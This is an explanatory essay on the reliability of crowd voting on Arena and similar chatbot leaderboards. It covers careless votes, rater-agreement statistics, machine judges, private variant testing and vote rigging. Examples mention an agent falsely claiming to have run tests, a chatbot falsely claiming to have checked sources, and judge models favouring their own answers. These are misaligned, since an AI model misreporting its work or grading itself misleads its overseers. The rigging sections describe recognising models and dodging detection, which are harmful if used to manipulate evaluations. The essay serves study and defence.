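Suppose three visitors to Arena compare two answers and vote for the one that contains a false date. Arena's data would show three identical votes even if one visitor clicked without reading either answer, another read both and missed the error, and the third noticed it but thought that answer explained the subject much better.

A careless click gives no information about the answers, so a site loses nothing by discarding it. An honest error does little harm when many other people vote, unless most of them make the same error. A visitor who knowingly chose the better explanation made no mistake, and a site that removed such votes would overstate the consensus.

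### What the usual checks miss

People who run paid crowd work can reject bad work and withhold payment. These checks are weaker on a site where visitors are anonymous and unpaid.

| Check | How it works | What it misses on an anonymous, unpaid site |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Contributors judge some pairs in which one answer is plainly broken | Visitors who leave after a vote or two, and errors subtler than those in the test pairs |
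| Repeated items | Contributors see the same pair again later, with the sides swapped | People who make the same mistake both times |
| Rate limits | The site caps the number of votes from one network address | Thousands of careless people who vote once each |
| Duplicate removal | The site drops copies of a prompt or report | Reworded copies (and it may drop independent reports of a real fault) |
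| Qualification | Contributors pass a test before they start | The views of everyone who would rather leave than take a test |

Known-answer questions work well for separating careful evaluators from people who click at random, if they stay long enough. Suppose a test has ten questions with two options each and a pass mark of eight. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, while a careful person who gets 95% of such questions right passes about 99% of the time. But a visitor who came to cast three votes will not answer ten test questions first.

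In 2024, Arena used bot detection, limited the daily votes from each network address, removed copies of the most common prompts, and compared each address's voting pattern with past patterns. Zhao, Rush and Goyal point out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that these filters mostly catch bots and do little to separate careful voters from careless ones. They suggest comparing each user's ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree about which models are better overall.

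That also takes many votes per person. Suppose a careful voter picks the higher-ranked model 65% of the time. Over 20 votes, a careful voter will pick it 13 times on average and a random clicker 10 times, but chance typically moves either total by about two.

### Agreement corrected for chance

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers often measure whether contributors agree with each other. The raw percentage can mislead, because people agree by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

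κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two people read the same 100 answers and each marks ten as flattering. They give the same verdict on 86 answers, but two people who each marked ten at random would agree on about 82, because both would leave most answers unmarked. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Only three answers were marked by both people, and 14 were marked by just one. The rarer the behaviour, the more the raw percentage overstates how reliable the raters are.

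Careful evaluators can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for each quality and each of four pairs of models. The highest of the 20 values was 0.27, and five were below zero.

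The study was small, but it makes it hard to defend filtering out people who disagree with the majority, because on questions like these the filter would also remove conscientious voters. The graduate students who fact-checked Arena battles for Chiang and colleagues agreed with each other much more. Their 79% to 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 to 0.8 if chance agreement was 50%. The type of question seems to matter as much as the quality of the raters.

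### Estimating reliability and truth together

A majority vote gives every contributor equal weight. Suppose three people read an agent's session record to decide whether the agent falsely claimed to have run its tests. One, who is right 90% of the time, says no. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say yes. Assume that yes and no were equally likely before anyone read the record.

If the true answer is no, the reliable reader is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true answer is yes, the reliable reader is wrong and the other two are right, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the answer is no is therefore

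0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%

although the majority said yes. It would take six of the weaker readers, all saying yes, to outweigh the reliable one. The starting odds matter as well. If only one session in ten contains a false claim, the probability of no rises to 97%.

The calculation requires each person's accuracy, which nobody knows in advance. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the contributors' accuracy and the true labels together. They had in mind medical records, in which clinicians who question the same patient may record different answers.

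The method starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote. It compares each person's answers with these labels to estimate that person's error rates. It then recalculates the probability of each label as in the example above, giving more weight to people with lower error rates. It repeats these two steps with the new labels until the numbers stop changing. Each person has a separate error rate for each true label, so the method can describe someone who misses half of all false claims but never reports one that isn't there.

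This may look circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain information about accuracy. In the example, the reliable reader would agree with each of the others on 58% of sessions, while those two would agree with each other on only 52%. If each person is equally accurate on yes and no, and p is the probability of being right, then for any two people

2 × (share of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

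The three pairs give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Without knowing any of the correct answers, we can calculate that (2p − 1)² for the reliable reader is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p is 0.9.

The same pattern would appear if the three were right only 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, so anyone using the method has to assume that people are usually better than chance. Two people also need to have read many of the same sessions, about 2,500 to tell 52% agreement from an even split.

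The method's most important premise is that people's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose the two weaker readers are really one person with two accounts, or two people who ask the same chatbot, so they agree on every session. The equations then give these two an estimated accuracy of 100% and the reliable reader only 58%. The method's verdicts match the copied ones on every session, and 40% of them are wrong. Repeating the calculation on more sessions would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong weights.

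Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one true label. That suits a question like whether a test ran, which somebody could check in the log. But if people disagree about whether a slur is acceptable, the method will treat the minority as inaccurate, even when the two sides are social groups with different experience of the word.

The method is useful for labelling session records or sorting reports, where an organiser can give the same item to several people. It doesn't fit ordinary Arena votes, because each visitor writes a new prompt and nobody else votes on the same two answers.

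### How far careless votes move a ranking

Zhao and colleagues tested how careless voting affects model rankings, using 55,000 votes that Arena had published, covering 64 models. They treated these votes as correct, replaced some with random ones, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
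| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. One would expect such shifts from luck among closely matched models. Random votes pull every result towards an even split, which narrows the gaps between models without favouring any of them. With 10% random votes, a model that would otherwise get 70% of votes against a rival gets 68%.

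The ranks were published without a range of uncertainty, and some of the movement may reflect the small sample, since the average model appeared in only about 1,700 of the votes. Drawing new samples from the original votes, with no random ones added, would show how far the ranks move by chance. Zhao and colleagues also knew of no study that measured how many Arena voters are careless, so the 10% is an assumption.

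The experiment therefore shows that small differences in rank are fragile. Even the top two places can be: The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM swapped first and second place by removing two votes out of 57,477. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

Careless votes do more harm when they are not random. Suppose 10% of voters choose the longer answer without reading either one. A model whose answers are always longer than those of an equally good rival would then win 55% of votes instead of 50%. That difference is worth about 35 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between the first and fifth chatbots of November 2026. Collecting more votes would reduce the effect of random clicks but would not remove this advantage.

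Arena has become more open since the experiment. Zhao and colleagues had asked for more public data, and in 2025 LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations from the site. Arena explained its ranking method that November and published the ranking code in December. Outsiders can now repeat the experiment on newer votes, but these changes don't filter out careless votes.

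### Contributions that a machine wrote

One remedy for careless voting is to ask voters for a written reason, which Zhao and colleagues think would make them consider their choice. However, voters can now ask a chatbot to write the reason.

Some paid workers were using AI to do their tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It classed 21 of them, or 46%, as machine-written. When they required 98% confidence, the figure fell to 15, or 33%.

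The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the program classed all five as human. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a program that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would still pass all five about 8% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from summaries of known origin, which the program classed correctly 99% of the time.

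A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested whether researchers could prevent this. It assigned 720 workers on another platform, Prolific, to nine versions of the task. Without any restrictions, an estimated 28% of summaries were machine-written. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing the text as an image they couldn't copy, together reduced this to 16%. Of the 31 workers who showed the clearest signs of using one, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

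The machine-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the essential keywords compared with 31% in the human ones. They were also much more alike. That might not matter to a researcher who only wants good summaries, but someone who wants a hundred people's views would get fewer independent views than the number of contributors suggests.

These figures describe 2023, when chatbots were new. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect free text, 44 had seen machine-written responses. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%.

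The survey counts researchers who noticed the problem, so it cannot show what share of contributions are machine-written. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, and most respondents worked on language technology. But some of the 56 who had not noticed the problem may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

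Researchers mostly spotted machine text by its AI-like writing style and by unusually fast answers, each of which helped 28 of the 44. Only five used automated detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable. Before collecting their data, 31 of the 44 took precautions. Most of these warned workers or included attention checks, ten disabled copying and pasting, and six added puzzles to stop bots. All 31 still found machine-written text, but this does not prove that the precautions were useless, because researchers whose precautions worked perfectly would not be among the 44.

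Velutharambath and colleagues recommend short, meaningful tasks that people want to do themselves, and supervised sessions when a human response is essential. They also suggest analysing the data with and without the suspicious responses, to see whether the conclusion depends on them. Rejecting every suspicious response would punish some honest workers. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions because they seemed suspicious.

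How much a contributor's use of a chatbot matters depends on the kind of contribution. If a user has a chatbot tidy up a fault report, an investigator can still rerun the prompt, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the report. This help may also bring in reports from people who write English poorly. But a vote is evidence only because a person made the judgement. If voters ask a chatbot which answer is better, the ranking starts to measure that chatbot's preferences.

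### Replacing the crowd with machine judges

Some evaluators use machine judges openly, because a machine can apply the same standard to 100,000 answers. In July 2026, Arena introduced automatic scores called AutoEval. They come from a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single number for how much people are likely to prefer it. Arena trained the model on millions of its visitors' votes.

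To score a new chatbot, AutoEval takes real prompts from the site and has the chatbot answer them. The reward model then compares each new answer with another chatbot's answer to the same prompt. If it gives them the numbers s₁ and s₂, the new chatbot receives a fraction of a vote:

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with e^s as an answer's strength. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on other chatbots and calculates the scores as usual, which takes less than an hour.

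Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applying it only to chatbots released later. The automatic ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two chatbots were more than 15 points apart, AutoEval always picked the better one. It also predicted people's votes 8% to 10% more accurately than the general chatbots Arena used as judges.

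Chatbots acting as judges also favour their own answers. In Arena's study of September 2026, they chose these answers 70% more often than humans did. This is a relative difference, so if humans chose a chatbot's answer in 40% of comparisons, the chatbot would choose it in 68%.

The two results are compatible because AutoEval's judge learned to predict votes and does not compete on the leaderboard, so it has no answers of its own to favour. Arena's success with it is therefore not evidence that a chatbot can be trusted to grade its own answers.

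Self-preference is also hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that this explains much of the preference in strong models, though a harmful bias remains where their answers are wrong. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controlled for quality by comparing judges with one another. Eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. Each model, including those with some of the weakest answers, ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

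*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, compared judges' scores with human scores and with those of judges from other model families, and found that none of the three families it tested showed a detectable preference for its own answers. The bias may therefore depend on the model and the task, so evaluators have to test the particular judge they use.

A judge can also be too lenient towards every model. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, 14 models judged feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Such a judge makes a bad model look much closer to a good one than it is, as mislabelled sessions could in the Arena Alignment Index.

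### What a high correlation can hide

AutoEval's correlation of 0.98 concerns the order of the whole list. If Arena used Spearman's rank correlation, the most common measure, the formula is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose AutoEval ranks 40 models and puts one of them 14 places too high, which pushes 14 others down by one place each. The sum of the squared differences is 196 + 14 = 210, and the correlation is still just above 0.98. Arena says that most automatic scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error, so large mistakes must be uncommon. But a model that behaves in a new way is the likeliest exception.

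The reward model can judge a new behaviour only by its resemblance to answers that people have already voted on. Suppose a new chatbot falsely claims to have checked its sources. If earlier chatbots rarely did this, the votes contain little evidence of how people react to it, and the reward model may score the answer higher for sounding thorough. Voters may also like the answer at first, then mark such answers down once they discover the claim is false. AutoEval would miss that change until Arena retrained it on newer votes. Arena acknowledges that people's preferences keep changing and that the training has to keep up with them.

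Even perfectly predicted votes might not reveal the habit. Suppose it appears in 1% of answers, and the chatbot loses all of those comparisons when it would otherwise have won half. Its share of votes against an equal rival falls from 50% to 49.5%, a drop of about 3.5 rating points. Arena treats models within five points of each other as indistinguishable. The reward model also learns from voters who overlook factual errors, so as it gets better at predicting their votes, it may also reproduce their oversights more closely.

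*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that measuring a machine judge only by its accuracy or its correlation with human preferences can hide the judge's peculiarities. A more direct test is to take ordinary answers, insert a false claim of finished work into a copy of each, and see whether the judge scores the altered copies lower. An evaluator can repeat this test for every behaviour people have already described. People still need to read the new model's answers to find behaviours nobody has described, starting with the answers on which their votes and the automatic votes disagree.

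## Manipulated votes and unequal access

Unlike random votes, which blur a ranking, rigged votes all push it in one direction. Arena's main protection, hiding the models' names until after the vote, is weak because each model's wording is distinctive. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple programs to recognise 22 models by their answers. With the best prompts, the programs identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers tested the effect of rigged votes on the rankings only in simulation. They told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences.

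### Why votes on other models matter

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that people can rig a model's ranking by voting in battles where it doesn't appear, as well as by voting for it when it does. Arena had over 190 models at the time, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of battles.

This is possible because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together. Suppose models A and B have never been paired, but each has had 100 battles with model C. B won 60 and A won 58. On Arena's scale, B is 70 points above C and A is 56 points above C, so B ranks first. Five false votes for C against B would cut B's lead over C to 50 points, and A would then rank first even though none of the new votes involved A.

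On a real leaderboard, each vote has a much smaller effect. Min and colleagues simulated rigging on top of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. With 20,000 new votes, the target model rose an average of four places when the rigger acted only in battles that included it, and about ten places when the rigger used every battle. They say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but most of their results use 20,000, a little over 1% of the total.

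In one test, the target model started in 92nd place and rose five or six places without appearing in any of the rigged battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced this gain by only about one place.

### The price of a higher rank

Huang and colleagues estimated how many votes it would take to move models at both ends of the leaderboard. In their simulation, the rigger votes only in battles where the target model seems to be present.

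| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Someone rigging the rankings has to send about 65 prompts for every vote, which gives the site's operators a chance to notice the manipulation. Models near the top are usually harder to move up or down the rankings because they already have tens of thousands of votes.

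The researchers also worked out what an attack would cost:

total cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the recognition program

If the site has no defences, one account is enough and actions (prompts or votes) cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the recognition program, which the researchers priced at $440. Requiring a login and limiting how much each account can do raises the total cost of accounts and actions. Rejecting repeated prompts raises the cost of the recognition program, because the attacker must prepare it for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that price, the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to first would cost about $99,000.

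That cost would stop most enthusiasts but not a large company. Model developers have the most to gain from rigging the votes, and they might not even have to pay it, since they can recognise their own models' answers much more easily than outsiders can.

### Finding the riggers

A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues found that this catches a rigger who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those battles. They suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking will disagree with honest voters in ways the site can detect. Larger alterations catch more riggers but make the published ranking less accurate.

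Min and colleagues tested similar checks. Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of rigging. Comparing each user's votes with the normal pattern worked at first, but a rigger who disguised part of their activity reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept most of the gain.

They also tried discarding unlikely results, such as a win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. The rigger still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest version of the filter. The filter also removes honest votes. If a model wins 75% of its battles against a weaker rival, the filter deletes the 25% that it loses, and the model appears to win every time.

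By January 2025, Arena was strengthening its existing checks with logins and puzzles that are hard for bots. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because votes cast by a skilled manipulator would look like ordinary votes.

### Manipulation without false votes

A ranking can also go wrong when every vote is honest. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to study two ways this can happen.

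One way to manipulate a ranking is to choose prompts that suit a particular model. In the simulation, adding battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Each added vote could be a sincere judgement of the two answers, so a check for suspicious voters would find nothing. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers picked each model's best language from all those with at least 20 battles, then added up to 10,000 copies of past results in that language. If a model had been lucky in as few as 20 battles, the copying would have made its luck look like a lasting strength.

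The other way is to add models to the leaderboard. If model A beats model C in 90% of battles and model B beats C in only 60%, entering several copies of C improves A's average record relative to B's, although neither A nor B has changed. Fleisig and colleagues compare this to the Borda count, an election rule that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them. Kiribati uses the rule in some elections, and political scientists have documented people there nominating extra candidates to help a favourite.

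Each method raised some models by up to 15 places. Together they raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this version, the largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

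Larger leaderboards are harder to rig, but only in proportion to their number of votes. In this dataset, fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total, could raise a model two or three places. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

### The best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, is about advantages that developers can gain without rigging votes. It draws on 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Its lead author and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and the paper acknowledges this.

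The best-known finding is about private testing, in which Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under false names to see how voters react. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Developers could then release the variant they preferred, and the scores of the others stayed private.

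Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is partly luck, and the highest one probably had the most. On average,

best score = true score + s × m

where s is the standard error of one score and m is the average highest value among that many random draws from a standard bell curve. A score from 2,000 votes against evenly matched rivals has a standard error of about 8 points.

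| Identical variants tested | m | Average overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 |

A developer that enters only one variant doesn't get the sixteen-point bonus, which is most of the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked chatbots of November 2026.

The researchers also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

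Arena, then called LMArena, answered these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since identical copies with intervals this wide would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who chooses the highest score is exploiting this noise.

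LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The paper also reports that gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which roughly agrees with the figure of about 14 from the formula above.

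LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from real improvements to the model. This is mostly true if the variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of 27 variants would score about 43 points above the average, with about 37 points from real differences and 6 from luck. However, "real" here means better at winning Arena's votes. A variant that wins by sounding friendlier may be no better at anything else, and a competitor that could test only one variant had no chance to pick the best of several.

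In its first public response, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because a developer can still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favoured large companies. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Counting image models, it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, but at least four of the nine were part of the researchers' own experiment. LMArena also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. This suggests the existing policy was not clear enough, and smaller laboratories may not have known they could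 ask to do this.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena's plans included neither. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would reduce the overstatement, because the lucky votes from the test would become a smaller share of the total. If the test also used 2,000 votes, the average overstatement for 27 identical variants would fall from 16 points to 8. A developer that tested exactly ten variants would avoid the label, although its score could still be about 12 points too high.

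### Llama 4 Maverick

New votes can correct a lucky score only if the model on the leaderboard is the one people use. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. This may be because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", while users had access to a different one.

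Arena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a customised model, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the released version to the site, and said it was changing its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

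The votes may well have accurately recorded how people judged the experimental version, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the released one. The published battles have the same limitation, since they show what voters preferred but not how the released model would have answered. To find out, someone could give the released model the same prompts and ask people to compare its answers with the experimental version's, without telling them which is which.

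It is also unclear how much selection contributed to Maverick's second place. Meta had tested 27 private variants, but the researchers had no access to their scores. The experimental version may have been far better than the others at winning votes, or it may have scored highest by luck among several similar versions. Publishing all 27 scores, with the vote count for each, would largely settle this.

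Arena did not regard the private testing itself as a problem. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, Arena said it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other developers.

### Who receives the data

A battle also gives developers a prompt from a real user. Developers that host their own models receive every prompt that Arena sends to those models. If another company hosts a model, the model's developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from the model's battles.

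*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, together slightly more than the share of all 124 open models in the study. LMArena disputed the figures for open models, saying the paper put their share at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper counts 41 fully open-source models, which received 8.9% of the data, separately from 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but which have more restrictive terms. The open-weight models received 29.7%, so the total for open models is 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

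The shares are unequal partly because Arena shows some models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this improves the site for users. This is a sensible way to run a free chatbot service, but it also means that the companies already in the lead learn the most about what voters ask.

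This knowledge is useful because Arena's users repeat prompts. In January 2025, they sent exact copies of 7.3% of the prompts from the month before. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena's battles.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
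|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model. The paper reports that the win rate more than doubled, a gain of 112%, while scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly.

LMArena replied that the experiment provides no evidence about the live leaderboard, since ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers answer that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on models that hadn't been trained in this way, and it could be lower for models that had. The comparison data also consisted largely of instructions, mathematics and code, so ordinary conversations from another source might have helped just as much. The experiment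 makes it plausible that Arena's data gives developers an advantage on Arena, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is or that any company has used it.

### Retired models and open records

Arena also decides when to stop showing a model. The researchers found that it had effectively retired 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones.

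Retiring a model can distort a ranking if users' questions change afterwards. The paper illustrates this with a simulation of four models, in which model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is retired before the second kind becomes common, its record consists mainly of battles it was likely to lose. In the simulation, retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four models. The researchers chose these numbers to show that the problem can occur, so they don't indicate how much it affects Arena's real ranking.

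LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. In April 2026 it released a dataset of past leaderboards, which makes it easier to see how a model's rank changed as other models were added or removed. Neither this dataset nor the December 2025 ranking code shows how many variants a developer tested privately or how those variants scored, so they don't resolve the paper's main objection.

### Arena's paying customers

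In September 2025, Arena began selling a service called AI Evaluations. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the service gives AI laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision* puts Arena's annualised revenue at $30 million around the time of its January 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. In June, Arena's *$100M in eight months* announced that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $100 million. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring. An unhappy large customer could therefore cut its spending quickly.

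In its defence, Arena says it remains "free and independent" and evaluates the laboratories' models "transparently and openly". It also has a commercial reason to be fair, because if people stopped trusting its evaluations, laboratories would have little use for them.

The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* ends in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so its findings are not evidence that payments influence the ranking. The unequal treatment it describes must have had other causes. The researchers suggest that some of it may have resulted from separate design choices and concessions to large developers over time.

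Arena still chooses how often to show each model, when to retire it and how many private tests to allow. These decisions now carry more risk because each can help a customer even if nobody changes a vote and the published ranking code works correctly. An independent auditor with access to Arena's records could check for this by comparing how Arena treats paying and non-paying developers whose models have similar scores. The auditor could also compare how Arena treated each developer before and after it became a customer, to help separate the effect of payment from the fact that the largest laboratories tend to have both the best models and the most money.

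## Who takes part, and whose judgement counts

Even if Arena treated every developer equally, its rankings would describe only the people who choose to vote there. These volunteers ask different things from other users and notice different faults. A programmer may enjoy testing two chatbots on a bug, while someone writing a funeral speech probably doesn't want to compare two drafts. A lawyer is much more likely than a student to spot an invented court case. Many people who notice a fault never report it, because they are busy or don't know where to send it. Prolific's *HUMAINE* argues that sites where anyone can vote probably attract too many people who are comfortable with technology, but nobody can check this on a site that collects no information about its voters.

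Which model people prefer depends heavily on what they ask. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a program that ranks models separately for each prompt. On 41,507 Arena votes set aside for testing, these rankings predicted the winner much better than the single overall ranking did, and the improvement was several times as large as the overall ranking's improvement over guessing. A leaderboard can therefore change when a different crowd brings different questions, even if the models and people's standards stay the same.

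### How a pattern disappears in an average

Suppose a model invents quotations in 20% of its Swahili conversations and 1% of all others, and Swahili speakers are much rarer among the contributors than among the model's users.

| Language | Share of contributed conversations | Share of all users' conversations | Rate of invented quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| All others | 99% | 90% | 1% |

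A sample of 2,000 contributed conversations would contain about 24 with invented quotations, four of them in Swahili. Without the Swahili fault there would be about 20, and chance typically moves that number by four or five, so the total would not raise suspicion. The fault is obvious when the 20 Swahili conversations are examined separately, because if the true rate there were 1%, four or more cases would occur less than once in 20,000 such samples.

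An investigator who knows how many users write in each language can correct the average by reweighting:

estimated rate = sum over groups of (share of users' conversations × rate in the group)

Here that gives 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%, compared with 1.2% in the contributed sample. Each Swahili conversation now counts ten times as much, which makes the result less certain. The 95% interval for four cases in 20 is about 8% to 42%, so the overall rate could be from 1.7% to 5.1%, even if the rate in other languages is exactly 1%.

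If no contributor writes in Swahili, reweighting can't change the estimate, which stays at 1%. Reweighting also corrects only for recorded traits. If all the Swahili-speaking contributors are software developers, it uses them to represent Swahili-speaking farmers and nurses too.

### PRISM

Researchers can only find out how much rankings depend on who votes if they know who the voters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The participants included samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US, roughly matched to the census. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas so that each region of the world had a similar number of participants. Everyone first completed a survey about their background and values. They were then asked to hold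 two conversations about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

Background had some influence on what people discussed. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. The researchers tested many such links between traits and topics, and 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Participants' preferences differed even when they asked the same questions, so different topics can't explain all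 the disagreement.

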